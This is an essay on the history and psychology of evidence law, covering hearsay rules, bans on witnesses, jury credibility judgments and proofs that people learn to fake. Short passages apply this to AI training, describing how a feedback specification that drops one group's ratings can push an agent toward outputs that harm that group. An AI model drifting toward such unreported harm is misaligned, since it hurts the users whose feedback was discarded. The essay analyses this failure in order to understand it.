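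Several facts count against Wigmore's view that the hearsay rule arose from distrust of jurors. The English courts of equity, where a judge decided without a jury, also excluded hearsay. Wigmore explained this as imitation of the jury courts. But Damaška's *Of Hearsay and Its Analogues* (1992) points out that Church courts on the continent restricted second-hand testimony too, and they had professional judges and no English jury courts to imitate. Gilbert objected to hearsay for a different reason, which was that the original speaker had not been under oath, and a court would not have believed him even if he had appeared and said the same thing unsworn. Frederick Koch, a Canadian lawyer, argues that Wigmore overlooked four of the rule's five original justifications and had no good reason to connect the fifth with the failings of jurors.

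Damaška attributes these rules to how English trials worked. Trials were fast. Langbein reports that in the 1730s the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, held twelve to twenty felony jury trials a day. If a witness unexpectedly repeated what an absent person had said, the other side had no time to find that person, and reassembling a jury later was difficult. No higher court regularly reviewed the facts. The parties also chose their own evidence, so a litigant might prefer a well-spoken second-hand witness to an awkward original one. Continental judges, who gathered the evidence themselves and heard cases in stages, could send for the original speaker before the next hearing.

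This explanation fits the continental evidence better than Wigmore's, though they could both be right, since a rule can have several causes. To the extent that courts excluded hearsay because they had no time to go back to the source, a process that can do so has less need to exclude it.

### What exclusion cost

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made the most damaging criticism of the bans on witnesses in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). He argued that a law barring a class of people from testifying gives everyone else a licence to commit crimes in front of them. Because the law is public, an offender can know in advance whose testimony a court will refuse, and he only has to make sure that nobody else is watching.

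The argument implies that the harm from a ban depends on how offenders respond to it. Suppose a court refuses to hear one witness in twenty. If crimes were spread evenly, it might convict slightly too rarely. But once offenders know the rule, they can choose their victims by it. The failed prosecutions will then mostly be for crimes against the excluded people, who are often the only witnesses to what others do to them. Before 1828, for example, a burglar seen only by Quakers had little to fear from their testimony.

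In California in the early 1850s, a jury convicted George Hall, a white man, of murdering Ling Sing, a Chinese miner. Three Chinese men had testified against Hall, according to *Ling Sing*, a short biography from San Francisco State University. An 1850 state law barred any "Black or Mulatto person, or Indian" from giving evidence for or against a white man. The law did not mention Chinese people, but in *People v. Hall* (1854) the California Supreme Court ruled that it covered them.

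Chief Justice Murray argued that "Indian" had once included Asian peoples, because Columbus believed he was in Asia when he gave the name to the people he met, and that the word must still include them in law. He also argued that "Black", in this statute, meant anyone who was not white. Even if the wording had been doubtful, he added, public policy would have led the court to the same decision, because people who could testify might soon claim the right to vote, sit on juries and become judges. He called Chinese dishonesty "proverbial" but did not discuss whether these three witnesses had told the truth. The court reversed Hall's conviction, with one of the three justices dissenting.

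The ban also hurt people it was meant to protect. In *Speer v. See Yup Co.* (1859), a white plaintiff suing a Chinese association offered a Chinese witness. Citing *Hall*, the same court upheld the refusal to hear the witness because the civil version of the law applied to any case with a white party, whichever side wanted the testimony. In 1863 the legislature let Black witnesses testify but wrote the exclusion of Chinese witnesses into the statute. The ban ended in 1873.

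Kentucky had a similar law, and a case there came very close to Bentham's description. In 1868 two white men killed several members of a Black family, the Fosters. One victim lived long enough to name the attackers, and a young daughter survived. State law barred Black witnesses from testifying against white defendants, so federal prosecutors brought the case in a federal court and won convictions. In *Blyew v. United States* (1872) the US Supreme Court overturned the convictions, holding that the federal court had no power to hear the case. Justice Bradley dissented, writing that refusing a whole class's evidence gave "unrestricted license and impunity to vindictive outlaws and felons".

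Defenders of such bans could answer that false testimony also has victims. The California court spoke of witnesses who would "swear away the life" of a citizen. The danger is real, but the jury can disbelieve a doubtful witness, and the accused can question him and call others. The jury cannot make up for honest testimony it never hears. Bentham's argument is strongest for crimes that happen in private and weaker where other evidence is plentiful, since a ban then does little harm.

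The ban on interested witnesses also discouraged people from suing. A shopkeeper who had sold goods on credit with nobody else in the shop could not testify to the sale or call the customer to admit it. Injured people had the same difficulty. Abraham and White's *The Transformation of the Civil Trial and the Emergence of American Tort Law* argues that few Americans sued over accidents before 1850 partly because the injured person's own account was often the only evidence, and no court would hear it. Historians can count the cases that failed for lack of a witness, but court records contain little trace of those that people never brought because they knew they would fail.

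### The parties are allowed to speak

Parliament removed the ban on interested witnesses in stages over 55 years.

| Year | Change in England |
|---|---|
| 1843 | People with a financial interest or a criminal conviction may testify, but the parties and their spouses still may not |
| 1846 | Parties may testify in the new county courts, which hear small claims |
| 1851 | Parties may testify in most civil cases |
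| 1898 | Defendants may testify under oath in all criminal cases |

The 1843 Act opens by stating that "the Inquiry after Truth in Courts of Justice is often obstructed" by the existing bans. It says that the people deciding a case should have all the facts and judge for themselves whether to believe each witness. In legal terms, a witness's interest became a question of weight rather than admissibility.

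Opponents predicted widespread perjury. They said that a litigant with a fortune at stake would swear to anything, and that honest parties would lose to liars. They also objected that if criminal defendants could testify, innocent but nervous ones would harm their own cases under questioning, and juries would treat those who stayed silent as guilty. The 1898 Act partly addressed the last concern by forbidding the prosecution to comment on a defendant's silence.

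In 1853, commissioners reviewing civil procedure reported that judges, lawyers and the public all thought the 1851 Act was working very well. That is evidence against a disaster, since people who used the courts every day would have noticed one. It is poor evidence about whether perjury increased, because judges and lawyers don't notice successful lies. The number of prosecutions for perjury would not settle the question either, because it depends partly on how keen the authorities are to prosecute.

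Long before 1898, criminal defendants could tell the jury their story, but not under oath. A guilty man's false denial was not perjury in 1850, but the same lie told under oath in 1900 was. Perjury would therefore have increased even if defendants had lied no more than before.

The law gave juries the job of deciding which of two sworn witnesses was lying, though nobody knew whether they could tell. Fisher (1997) argues in *The Jury's Rise as Lie Detector* that this happened because public confidence in verdicts mattered most. For centuries that confidence rested on the oath. If two witnesses swore to opposite stories, everyone in the room would see that oaths did not prevent lies, so the rules prevented such conflicts.

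Fisher supports this with the order in which the rules changed. Until the mid-sixteenth century, only the prosecution could call witnesses in a criminal trial. After that, defendants could too, but in trials for serious crimes their witnesses testified unsworn until around 1700. Defendants themselves could not testify under oath anywhere in the common-law world until the second half of the nineteenth century. At each of the earlier stages, a jury unsure whom to believe could prefer the side that had sworn.

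As the law stopped relying on the oath, it turned to the jury. A jury decides in private, gives no reasons and produces a single verdict, and higher courts do not review whom it believed. Fisher compares the jury room to a "black box" that hides mistakes from the public and so protects the system's reputation. He adds that there is little evidence that ordinary people detect lies much better than chance. The biggest changes came from shocks outside the courts, such as the political treason trials that preceded the Treason Act of 1696, and Fisher denies that faith in jurors drove the reforms.

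Fisher's account is strongest in explaining why, for a century and a half, the law kept defence witnesses from testifying under oath. If lawmakers had mainly feared that these witnesses would lie, the natural response would have been to make them swear. The account fits the 1843 Act less well, because the Act gives the search for truth as its reason, and Bentham had spent years arguing for such a change on the same ground. Fisher could reply that lawmakers' stated reasons don't explain why reform succeeded when it did. Either way, the fact that courts now leave credibility to juries is not evidence that juries are good at judging it.

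### A rule that discards a group's feedback

Bentham's argument has an exact counterpart in training, which follows from the same reasoning as the mirror-image proof by Everitt and colleagues. Suppose a chatbot can answer a type of question in style A or style B. One style harms a particular group of users, and only that group can tell which. The fixed specification discards their ratings, perhaps because someone judged them unreliable.

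The ratings the specification keeps are the same whichever style does the harm, so the agent can't learn from them which style to avoid. Collecting a million more ratings from everyone else would not help.

Now suppose the remaining raters slightly prefer A because it is shorter. Training will then push the agent towards A even if A is the harmful style, because training reinforces whatever raises the observed reward, and the harm no longer lowers it. Unlike Bentham's offender, who had to know the law and plan around it, the agent needs no such knowledge.

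The result holds only if nobody else can report the harm. If some of the remaining raters notice the harm and give lower ratings for it, part of the signal comes back, just as a white bystander could have testified against Hall. A specification can also silence a group without naming it. English law required witnesses to swear an oath, which excluded Quakers because they refused to swear. A specification that kept only the raters who usually agree with the majority would, in much the same way, silence a group whose experience of the system differs from everyone else's.

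## Are the rules right about when people tell the truth?

The hearsay rule keeps second-hand statements from the jury, but the Federal Rules of Evidence contain nearly thirty exceptions. Many of these name circumstances in which people supposedly tell the truth. If the absent speaker was dying, in shock, or talking to a doctor, the jury may hear the statement without the judge having to decide whether the speaker was honest.

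This scheme assumes that speakers in the listed circumstances are unusually reliable and that jurors would give other hearsay too much weight. Psychologists can test both assumptions, but the rules are much older than the research. Sevier notes that the drafters of the Federal Rules did not discuss any experiments when they explained in 1972 why they were keeping the ban on hearsay.

### Dying declarations

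A dying declaration is a person's statement about what is killing them, made when they believe death is near. In *Rex v. Woodcock* (1789), an English court said that at the point of death "every motive to falsehood is silenced", because the speaker expects to answer to God soon. The court treated this as equal to an oath, so the theory, like the oath, works only on believers. The committee that drafted the Federal Rules conceded that the religious reason no longer convinced everyone. It wrote that "powerful psychological pressures are present", but did not identify them.

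The federal exception for dying declarations covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases. If approaching death made people truthful, it would do so in a robbery case too. The limit makes more sense as a response to need, since a murder victim may be the only witness and can't come to court. The committee gave a similar reason for all the exceptions for unavailable speakers, saying that hearsay of a certain quality is better than no evidence at all.

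Sevier objects that dying people often have physical and mental impairments that affect what they perceive, remember and can say. Lack of oxygen impairs thinking, and health workers in a Brazilian study reported that dying patients commonly had visions of dead relatives. These findings are about error, not lying, and patients in care may differ from someone who has just been shot. A dying person may still have reasons to lie, such as wanting revenge or wanting to protect a relative.

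According to Lau (2018), in *Reliability of Dying Declaration Hearsay Evidence*, even modern defenders of the exception don't try to support it with science, and almost everyone assumes that nobody could. Lau tries, sorting statements from decided cases into types, comparing them with the available research, and offering a modern justification in place of the religious one. Such research can show which errors are likely, but not how often murder victims have named the wrong person, which is what a court would most like to know.

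### Excited utterances and present sense impressions

The hearsay exception for excited utterances covers statements about a startling event by someone still under its stress. Wigmore, who gave the exception its modern form, wrote that shock "stills the reflective faculties", so that the speaker blurts out a sincere response to what has just happened. Hutter, in *New York's Excited Utterance Hearsay Exception*, defends the exception but acknowledges that Wigmore had no psychological studies to support it. Wigmore did have precedent. In *Thompson v. Trevanion* (1693), a court admitted what an injured woman said immediately, before she had time to "devise or contrive" anything to her own advantage. Orenstein (1997), in *MY GOD!*, points out that the report of the case is too short to show whether the court trusted her because she was upset or because she spoke at once.

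Trust in present sense impressions rests on speed alone. The speaker describes an event as it happens or immediately afterwards, and so has little time to invent anything or forget what happened. In *Houston Oxygen Co. v. Davis*, quoted in Carolina Academic Press' *Present Sense Impressions*, the court reasoned that "there was no time for a calculated statement".

Orenstein cites research suggesting that a few seconds can be enough time to make up a lie. Williams, in *Abolishing the Excited Utterance Exception to the Rule Against Hearsay*, gives an example from the film *Casablanca*. A police captain watches Rick Blaine shoot a German officer, and seconds later tells his men to round up "the usual suspects". Williams argues that a court would admit the captain's words as an excited utterance to help prove that Blaine was not the killer.

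Sevier also cites a study by Whitty and colleagues, which found that planned lies were rarer than spontaneous ones, though he warns that research on the exceptions is scarce and should be read cautiously. The finding weakens the case for trusting spontaneous statements less than it seems to, because a court needs to know what share of those statements are lies, and that share can be small even when most lies are spontaneous. Suppose people make 10,000 unplanned statements, of which 80 are lies, and 100 planned statements, of which 20 are lies. Four out of five lies are spontaneous, but less than 1% of the spontaneous statements are lies, compared with 20% of the planned ones.

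The law professors Robert Hutchins and Donald Slesinger argued in 1928 that excitement may weaken the desire to lie, but that it also weakens the power to observe. In one experiment that Orenstein describes, people who watched a film of a robbery in which a boy was shot in the face remembered less detail than people who saw a non-violent version. Other psychologists think that stress can improve memory for the central facts of an event, and that it may occupy the mind too fully for a person to invent a story. The evidence is mixed, but Orenstein argues that the exception makes little sense on either view, because any such focusing effect is brief and courts routinely admit statements made half an hour after the event.

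Courts have also disagreed about how long excitement lasts. In *Regina v. Bedingfield* (1879), an English judge refused to let the jury hear a dying woman's cry of "see what Bedingfield has done to me", because she spoke moments after the attack and not during it. Wigmore thought this absurd and wanted the exception to apply for as long as the speaker was under stress. American courts followed him, but their rulings were inconsistent. A Florida court excluded a woman's statement made about an hour after a violent rape, while a Michigan court admitted a five-year-old's statement made twenty hours after an assault.

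Orenstein mainly objects that the exception describes only one way of reacting to shock. Many rape survivors are numb, frightened or ashamed, and say nothing for some time. Their later statements fall outside the exception, although the delay is no sign that they are lying. The test therefore excludes some honest speakers because they don't behave as Wigmore expected honest people to.

In 2014 Richard Posner, a prominent federal appeals judge, attacked both exceptions in a separate opinion in *United States v. Boyce*. He wrote that they "don't even have support in folk psychology" and that they rested on judicial habit. Two years later he also called the dying declaration exception a "fossil", though he thought most of the other exceptions were sound. The dispute affects many cases. Williams counted 571 reported American cases in a single year about whether to admit an excited utterance.

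Lau replied to Posner with reviews of the research on deception and perception, including *Review of Scientific Literature on the Reliability of Present Sense Impressions* (Lau, 2016), a memorandum for the committee that advises on the federal rules. Lau concluded that there is reason to think both kinds of statement may be reliable, and that both exceptions may be worth keeping. This is a fair answer to the charge that the exceptions have no support, but it is a modest claim.

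Hutter instead defends the exception by arguing that the New York judges who want to abolish it cite no recent experiments, and that there have been no widespread complaints that it leads to wrongful convictions. The first point is fair, but the second is weak because a jury that believes a false excited utterance returns a guilty verdict that looks like any other, and usually nobody finds out.

### Statements to doctors

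The exception for statements to doctors rests on a more practical theory. Patients have a selfish reason to be accurate, because lying about symptoms risks the wrong treatment. The drafters followed this reasoning when they considered which statements to admit. A patient's statement that a car hit him would qualify because the doctor needs to know it, but his statement that the car ran a red light would not.

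Elsewhere the federal exception goes further than its theory justifies, covering even what a person tells a doctor consulted only to testify. Someone who exaggerates a back injury to such a doctor may gain money and does not risk the wrong treatment. The drafters included these statements because juries often heard them anyway, as the basis for the doctor's opinion, and were unlikely to follow an instruction to use them only for that purpose.

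The research against this exception is thin. Sevier says people report lying to their doctors, and relies mainly on a 2015 survey by Zocdoc, a company that helps patients book appointments. In that survey, 22% of millennials and 12% of older people said they would rather confide in a trusted beauty or fitness professional than in a doctor. But withholding something from a doctor is different from lying to one. Sevier also cites a trial in which health promotion in barbershops lowered customers' blood pressure, but that trial did not measure honesty.

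### Do jurors give hearsay too much weight?

The American law professor Laurence Tribe gave the standard account of this worry in 1974, using what he called the "testimonial triangle". The witness who repeats a statement is cross-examined, but the declarant who made it is not, so the fear is that jurors will notice the witness's faults and overlook the declarant's.

To test this properly, experimenters need to know what happened. *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence* (Kovera, Park and Penrod, 1992) describes such a test at the University of Minnesota. Three graduate students watched two meetings between a lawyer and his client in the film *Anatomy of a Murder*, then described them on video after one day, two days or a week. Six more students watched these videos and repeated what they had heard either a day or a week later. The researchers scored every account against the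 film.

The number of items the eyewitnesses correctly recalled fell from 30 to 20 to 11 as the delay grew. The hearsay witnesses averaged 13 items after a day and fewer than 5 after a week. The researchers then asked 162 undergraduates to decide whether the lawyer had helped his client invent a defence. All of them watched an eyewitness, and 130 also watched a hearsay witness.

The undergraduates trusted hearsay less, giving eyewitnesses an average accuracy rating of 5.36 and hearsay witnesses 4.19. They also rated hearsay witnesses who had waited a day above those who had waited a week, by 4.69 to 3.54, although nobody had told them about the delays. But they failed to distinguish the eyewitness who recalled 30 items from the one who recalled 11. Courts admit eyewitnesses freely and restrict hearsay on almost the opposite assumption, that jurors can judge the accuracy of eyewitnesses better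 than that of hearsay witnesses.

The study has only nine witnesses, so some of the differences may come from how particular students spoke. None of the witnesses was lying. The hearsay witnesses mostly left things out, and each added only one or two false details on average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can recognise a thin second-hand account, but it gives little indication of whether they would catch a fluent false one.

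For *Testing Tribe's Triangle* (2015), Sevier recruited 687 people online to read about a theft of CDs, in which a bystander repeated what the store manager had said. Some versions gave readers a reason to doubt the bystander (such as having listened to loud music through earphones), the manager (such as having left his glasses on the counter), or both. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the likelihood of guilt at 4.45 when they had no such reason, 3.88 when they had reason to doubt only the manager, 3.64 when they had reason to doubt only the bystander, and 3.13 when they had reason to doubt both. The two middle ratings did not differ significantly, so readers did not overlook the reasons to doubt the absent manager.

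Some readers learned that the manager had shouted his accusation during the theft, which would make it an excited utterance. Others learned that he had made it calmly, after reflection. This difference decides whether a jury may hear the statement, but it had no significant effect on the readers' ratings of how much they believed it.

But the experiment has a serious weakness. Readers learned about the manager's glasses because the bystander mentioned them under cross-examination, while the traditional fear is about faults that stay hidden because nobody can question the person who has them. A second experiment, with 149 people, partly dealt with this by leaving out cross-examination. Readers learned what a stock boy had seen during a robbery, either from him or through a chain of one, two or three other people. Sevier ran a similar experiment in 2023, with usable answers from 156 people.

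| Who told the court | Likelihood of guilt, 2015 (1–7) | Share voting to convict, 2015 (calculated from Sevier's regression) | Strength of evidence, 2023 (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eyewitness | 5.48 | 72% | 4.09 |
| Someone he told | 4.31 | 57% | 3.23 |
| Someone that person told | 3.21 | 45% | 2.88 |
| One more person along | 2.51 | 21% | 2.15 |

Another 2023 experiment, with 118 usable participants, varied the reason for using hearsay. A customer's identification of a thief scored 5.51 when the customer testified. It scored 4.69 when an emergency operator repeated it because the customer had died, and 3.83 when the operator repeated it because the prosecutor feared the customer would do badly under questioning. People apparently consider why a witness is missing, at least when someone tells them the reason.

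These results count against the idea that jurors accept hearsay uncritically, but they don't show that jurors give it the right weight. Three retellings cut the strength of the evidence from 4.09 to 2.15. Whether that cut is too large depends on how often such stories stay accurate through three retellings, which can't be checked here because the theft never happened. In 2015 Sevier acknowledged that no study had compared jurors' judgments with the weight that probability theory would assign. Participants also read summaries on their own, whereas real jurors watch witnesses and argue with one another.

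A third 2023 experiment suggests that the public values the hearsay rule more for fairness than for preventing wrong verdicts. Sevier described a trial modelled on Raleigh's to 122 people. When the accuser testified in person, 52.5% were dissatisfied with the trial, compared with 90.2% when the prosecution used only the accuser's written confession. Of the dissatisfied people in the second group, 65.5% blamed unfairness more than the risk of a wrong verdict. Sevier proposes to rebuild the rule around the right to face an accuser. A rule with that purpose would be little help in deciding which feedback is accurate.

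### Can people ignore what they have heard?

When a witness blurts out something inadmissible, the judge may tell the jury to disregard it entirely, not just to give it less weight. Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies of such instructions, with 8,474 participants. They found that inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and that an instruction to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect. Jurors complied somewhat better when the judge gave a reason, although Kerri Pickel had found in a 1995 experiment that a legal explanation did not help.

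Judges also have trouble ignoring inadmissible information. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave judges hypothetical cases with or without a piece of such information. Settlement demands, privileged conversations between lawyer and client, and an alleged rape victim's sexual history all influenced the judges' decisions, sometimes even after the judges had ruled the information inadmissible themselves. The judges were able to ignore a confession that the police had obtained by violating the right to a lawyer.

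These experiments have an advantage over the hearsay studies because researchers don't need to know who was guilty. Evidence that jurors disregard should have no effect on their verdicts, so researchers can compare them with jurors who never heard it. But this comparison measures whether jurors obey the judge, not whether their verdicts are accurate. A juror who can't disregard a true confession disobeys the judge but may reach a more accurate verdict as a result.

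### Three centuries without an answer key

The theory behind excited utterances has lasted since about 1693. In *White v. Illinois* (1992), the US Supreme Court called such statements so trustworthy that cross-examination would add little. To show that the exception was "firmly rooted", the Court cited its adoption by the Federal Rules and most states, Wigmore's treatise, and *Thompson v. Trevanion*. Orenstein's account shows that these sources are not independent. Wigmore based his theory partly on *Thompson*, and the Federal Rules largely followed Wigmore. None of these sources was based on a test of the theory against statements known to be true or false.

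Courts could hardly have done so, because they rarely learn the truth after a verdict. DNA tests have occasionally proved a convicted person innocent, but those cases are not a representative sample, and most crimes leave no DNA to test. Sevier suggests studying the records of real trials, which would show how juries respond to hearsay outside the laboratory, but not whether the hearsay was true. A theory of honesty can therefore survive for centuries even if it is wrong, so its age is poor evidence for it.

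AI developers are in the same position when they ask people to rate advice or essays that have no agreed right answer. In other cases they can know the right answer. They can plant an error in a program and see who finds it, use arithmetic problems they can solve independently, or wait for an event that settles a forecast. They can also create the event that people will later describe, as the Minnesota researchers did.

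Sevier's experiments included a check of this kind. He asked participants questions about the story they had just read and excluded those who failed, which removed 44 of the 200 people in the first 2023 experiment and 79 of the 201 in the third. The checks showed who had not read carefully, but they could not show whose opinion about guilt was correct.

A developer can test a rule about honest feedback fairly easily by mixing questions with known answers into the raters' ordinary work. Suppose a fixed specification keeps only ratings from people who spend at least a minute on each answer. If these slow ratings are right 90% of the time and quick ones 80%, a conventional statistical test on about 200 of each would detect the difference four times out of five.

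The result would apply only to questions like those in the test. People who rate arithmetic accurately when they take their time may still be wrong about medical advice, however long they spend on it. Raters who recognise the test questions may take more care over them than over the rest. An answer key may also be feedback itself, as in Kohli's test of AI judges, where human annotators supplied it.

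## What happens when a rule names a proof that someone can manufacture?

A rule about honest feedback can pass every test its designers run and still fail once people with something to gain learn about it. Suppose a developer's slow raters are right 90% of the time and its quick raters 80%, and the developer starts paying only for ratings that took at least a minute. Quick raters can still get paid by leaving the page open for a minute before they click. Once they all do this, the rule no longer separates careful raters from careless ones, and if quick raters make up half the total, the ratings that satisfy the rule are right only 85% of the time.

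Courts have had this problem with confessions, business records and scientific research, each of which was a good sign of the truth until somebody learned to produce it on demand.

### Confessions under torture

From about the mid-thirteenth to the mid-eighteenth century, courts in continental Europe accepted a voluntary confession as full proof of a serious crime, in place of the two eyewitnesses they otherwise needed. This made sense at first, because the penalty was death or maiming and few innocent people would confess voluntarily.

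But few guilty people would either. Langbein points out that such a system could convict only criminals who acted in the open or repented. When nobody had seen the killing, judges could not easily get round the eyewitness requirement, but they could torture the suspect until he confessed.

A confession under torture was plainly not voluntary, so lawyers counted it only if the prisoner repeated it, free from torture, at a hearing a day or so later. Prisoners often withdrew their confessions at this hearing, but the court could then order more torture. Prisoners soon learned that only a "voluntary" confession would end the pain. The hearing could not show whether a prisoner would confess without coercion, because the threat of torture remained.

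A better safeguard was that examiners were supposed to obtain details that, in the words of a German statute of 1532, "no innocent person can know", without suggesting the answers. If the prisoner said that he had buried the dagger beneath a certain tree, the magistrate had to send somebody to look. Torture could make an innocent man say this, but it couldn't produce the dagger. In practice, examiners sometimes gave the details away, perhaps by accident, and an innocent prisoner might already know some of them. Some courts also made little effort to check what prisoners said.

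Without that check, a confession could be worthless as evidence. Suppose 80 of every 100 suspects who face torture are guilty, because the court orders torture only when the clues are strong. If torture makes 90% of the guilty and 90% of the innocent confess, the court convicts 72 guilty people and 18 innocent ones. So 80% of the people it convicts are guilty, the same share as among the suspects it tortured. The court is in effect convicting people on the clues alone, which its own rules treat as insufficient.

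Lawyers understood these faults in the Middle Ages, long before Beccaria and Voltaire attacked torture in the eighteenth century. Courts kept using torture because they had no other way to convict most people who committed crimes in secret. This changed as judges gained the power to impose lesser punishments on weaker proof, a power that an Austrian code of 1769 expressly gave them. In an earlier book, Langbein argued that torture had been declining since the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, well before governments abolished it.

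Langbein sees a similar pattern in American plea bargaining, where prosecutors offer lighter sentences to defendants who admit guilt. By the 1970s, guilty pleas produced as many as 99% of convictions for serious crimes in some places. Jury trials had become too slow for ordinary cases, taking an average of 7.2 days in Los Angeles in 1968. A few extra years in prison is a much milder threat than torture, and no doubt most defendants who plead guilty are guilty. But a large enough reduction in the sentence could also persuade an innocent defendant with a poor chance at trial to plead guilty, so a plea is weaker evidence than a confession made without such an offer.

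### Warnings at the police station

English and American courts admitted voluntary confessions and tried to exclude coerced ones. In *Rex v. Warickshall* (1783), an English court rejected a woman's confession made after promises of favour, because hope and fear can both produce false statements. The court still admitted the stolen goods found through her confession, since a promise could not have put them where they were found.

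American judges later decided whether a confession was voluntary by looking at all the circumstances. They found it hard to reconstruct what had happened during an interrogation, and the US Supreme Court came to think the risk of missing coerced confessions was too high. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), it added a simpler test. Before questioning a suspect in custody, police had to explain the rights to silence and to a lawyer, and the suspect had to waive them. Otherwise the prosecution generally could not use the answers.

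A suspect who knows that he can refuse to talk, and talks anyway, has probably chosen to. It is also much easier for a judge to check whether police gave a warning than whether they broke a suspect's will. Courts came to rely heavily on the warning. The Supreme Court observed in *Missouri v. Seibert* (2004) that a warning and waiver had become "a virtual ticket of admissibility". Defendants who had received the warning rarely persuaded a judge that their confessions were involuntary.

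Patrice Seibert's 12-year-old son, who had cerebral palsy, died in his sleep, and she feared a neglect charge. In her presence, two of her other sons and their friends planned to hide the circumstances of his death by burning the family's mobile home. They would leave Donald Rector, a mentally ill teenager who lived with the family, inside so that it would not look as if the 12-year-old had been alone. Rector died in the fire.

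Police arrested Seibert five days later and deliberately did not warn her of her rights. Officer Richard Hanrahan questioned her for 30 to 40 minutes, until she admitted knowing that Rector was meant to die. After a 20-minute break, he turned on a tape recorder, read her the warnings and had her sign a waiver. He then asked her the same questions again, reminding her of her earlier answers when she hedged. He testified that he had learned to repeat a question "until I get the answer that she's already provided once".

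A national police training organisation already promoted the technique Hanrahan used, and an Illinois police manual explained how to do it. The technique took advantage of *Oregon v. Elstad* (1985), in which an officer had failed to warn a young burglary suspect during a brief exchange in the suspect's living room. The Supreme Court treated this as an honest mistake and admitted the full confession the suspect made later, after a proper warning. Justice Brennan objected that the ruling would invite police to question first and warn later, but the majority replied that he was distorting its reasoning.

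Some trainers took advantage of a different exception, which lets prosecutors use an unwarned statement to discredit a defendant who tells a different story at trial. They encouraged officers to keep questioning suspects who had already claimed their rights. Most police manuals did not recommend questioning suspects before warning them, but several reported cases involve officers who questioned first.

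Five of the nine justices voted to exclude Seibert's second confession but disagreed about the rule. Four of them, led by Justice Souter, asked whether a warning at that point could still have told her she had a real choice. They thought not, because she had already told the police nearly everything and the same officer resumed questioning her in the same place after a short break. Nobody had told her that the prosecution couldn't use her first confession, so she might reasonably have assumed it was too late to stop.

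Justice Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote, wanted to exclude such confessions only when police used the two-step method deliberately and did not repair the damage, for example by waiting a substantial time or explaining that the first statement was probably inadmissible. O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, thought *Elstad* required a different result.

Kennedy's test is more lenient toward officers who make honest mistakes, but it gives officers who acted deliberately a reason to describe their plan as an oversight. Souter noted that officers would rarely admit their intentions as openly as Hanrahan had, so he relied on facts that a court could establish without asking what the officer intended. This makes his test harder to evade, but also harder for an honest officer to apply, because no single fact on his list is decisive.

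Seibert's second confession resembles the medieval hearing. In both cases, officials obtained a confession by a method the law forbade, paused, and then had the prisoner repeat it under conditions the law accepted. But nobody tortured Seibert, and the Court did not find that her confession was false. Souter's opinion did not decide whether it was involuntary. The case is good evidence that police can satisfy a test of free choice while giving the suspect little choice, but it is not evidence that the method produces false confessions.

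### The railroad's accident report

American courts once required the person who made an entry in a firm's books to identify it in court. This became impractical as firms grew. In one federal prosecution, the court rejected a bank's records because nobody could say which of its 18 bookkeepers had made the entries. Congress responded in 1936 with an Act that admitted any record made "in the regular course" of business, if the business regularly made such records.

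The idea behind the Act was that firms keep accurate books because they depend on them. An English judge had explained that a clerk has no reason to make a false entry, since inventing one takes more trouble than writing down the truth, and colleagues can see the book and expose the lie. Customers also notice when a shop overcharges them.

On Christmas Day in 1940, a train hit a car at a level crossing in Massachusetts, killing a woman and severely injuring her husband, who was driving. He sued, saying that the train had come without a bell, a whistle or a proper headlight. Two days after the crash, a railroad manager had interviewed the train driver and taken a signed statement, with a state official present. The train driver died before the trial, so the railroad offered his statement as evidence instead. It proposed to prove that it regularly took such statements after accidents, which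 was all that the Act's wording seemed to require.

The trial judge excluded the statement, and the appeals court agreed. Frank (1942), in *Hoffman v. Palmer*, wrote for the majority that it was "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". He argued that lawyers had always understood "regular course of business" to exclude records whose authors had a strong reason to lie, even if a company rule required the records. A Washington state court had admitted a streetcar conductor's routine report as evidence of whether a woman had been on board, but it refused a conductor's report of an accident because he knew that it might lead to a lawsuit. Frank also mentioned an earlier court's observation that "the waves are almost always mountain high" in the formal statements sailors make after disasters at sea.

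The US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). It reasoned that a railroad needs payrolls and bills to run trains, while accident reports were mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading". If a regular practice were enough, any company could make its own version of an accident admissible by setting up a system to record such accounts.

The railroad had a reasonable counterargument. Under the Act, the other circumstances in which someone made a record affected its weight but not its admissibility, and jurors could see for themselves that a train driver might defend himself. Excluding his statement also left them without his account. The Court answered that the Act's provision applied only to records that already qualified as regular business. Its point about other companies is more persuasive because it concerns what firms would do after the ruling. A jury might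 correctly discount one slanted report, but a company with a standard procedure can produce a favourable report for every accident, and the opposing lawyer can't cross-examine any of them.

Frank and the Supreme Court also used different tests. Frank asked whether the author had a strong motive to misrepresent, and he expressly did not rule out records just because a firm made them partly to preserve evidence. The Supreme Court asked why the record was made. Its test is easier to apply to a whole category of documents, but it could exclude a report by an employee with no reason to favor either side.

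Courts have allowed some accident reports into evidence. *Evidence-Hearsay-Admissbility of Accident Reports Under the Federal Business Records Act*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes a case in which an appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had excluded a report on a seaman's fall. The seaman's superior had written the report to accompany a compensation claim. The current Federal Rules of Evidence still admit regular business records, but the opposing party can keep one out by showing that its source or how the firm prepared it makes it untrustworthy.

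### Research made for the courtroom

In a 1993 case, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges several factors to consider before admitting scientific testimony, including whether the work had been peer reviewed and published in a journal. Publication is a useful sign because it gives independent scientists a chance to find mistakes. The case then returned to a federal appeals court, which ruled in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995).

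Two children born with limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug prescribed to about 17.5 million American women. Every published study had concluded that the drug did not cause such defects. The children's experts disagreed, relying on new analyses of other people's data, experiments on animals, and the drug's chemical similarity to other suspect drugs. They assured the court that scientists would generally accept their methods. That assurance closely followed the wording of the legal test then in force, and any expert willing to testify could have written it.

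Judge Kozinski, writing for the court, wanted evidence that the experts had not created for the case, and he found research they had done before the lawsuit and independently of it most persuasive. A scientist who reached a conclusion before anyone offered to pay for it is less likely to have tailored it to a client, and the earlier work limits how far they can adjust it later. Lawyers also have less chance to shop for the answer they want, because few scientists are already studying any particular question. Kozinski's description of such research as done "in the usual course of business" is close to the reasoning in *Palmer*. None of the children's experts had studied whether Bendectin caused limb defects before lawyers hired them.

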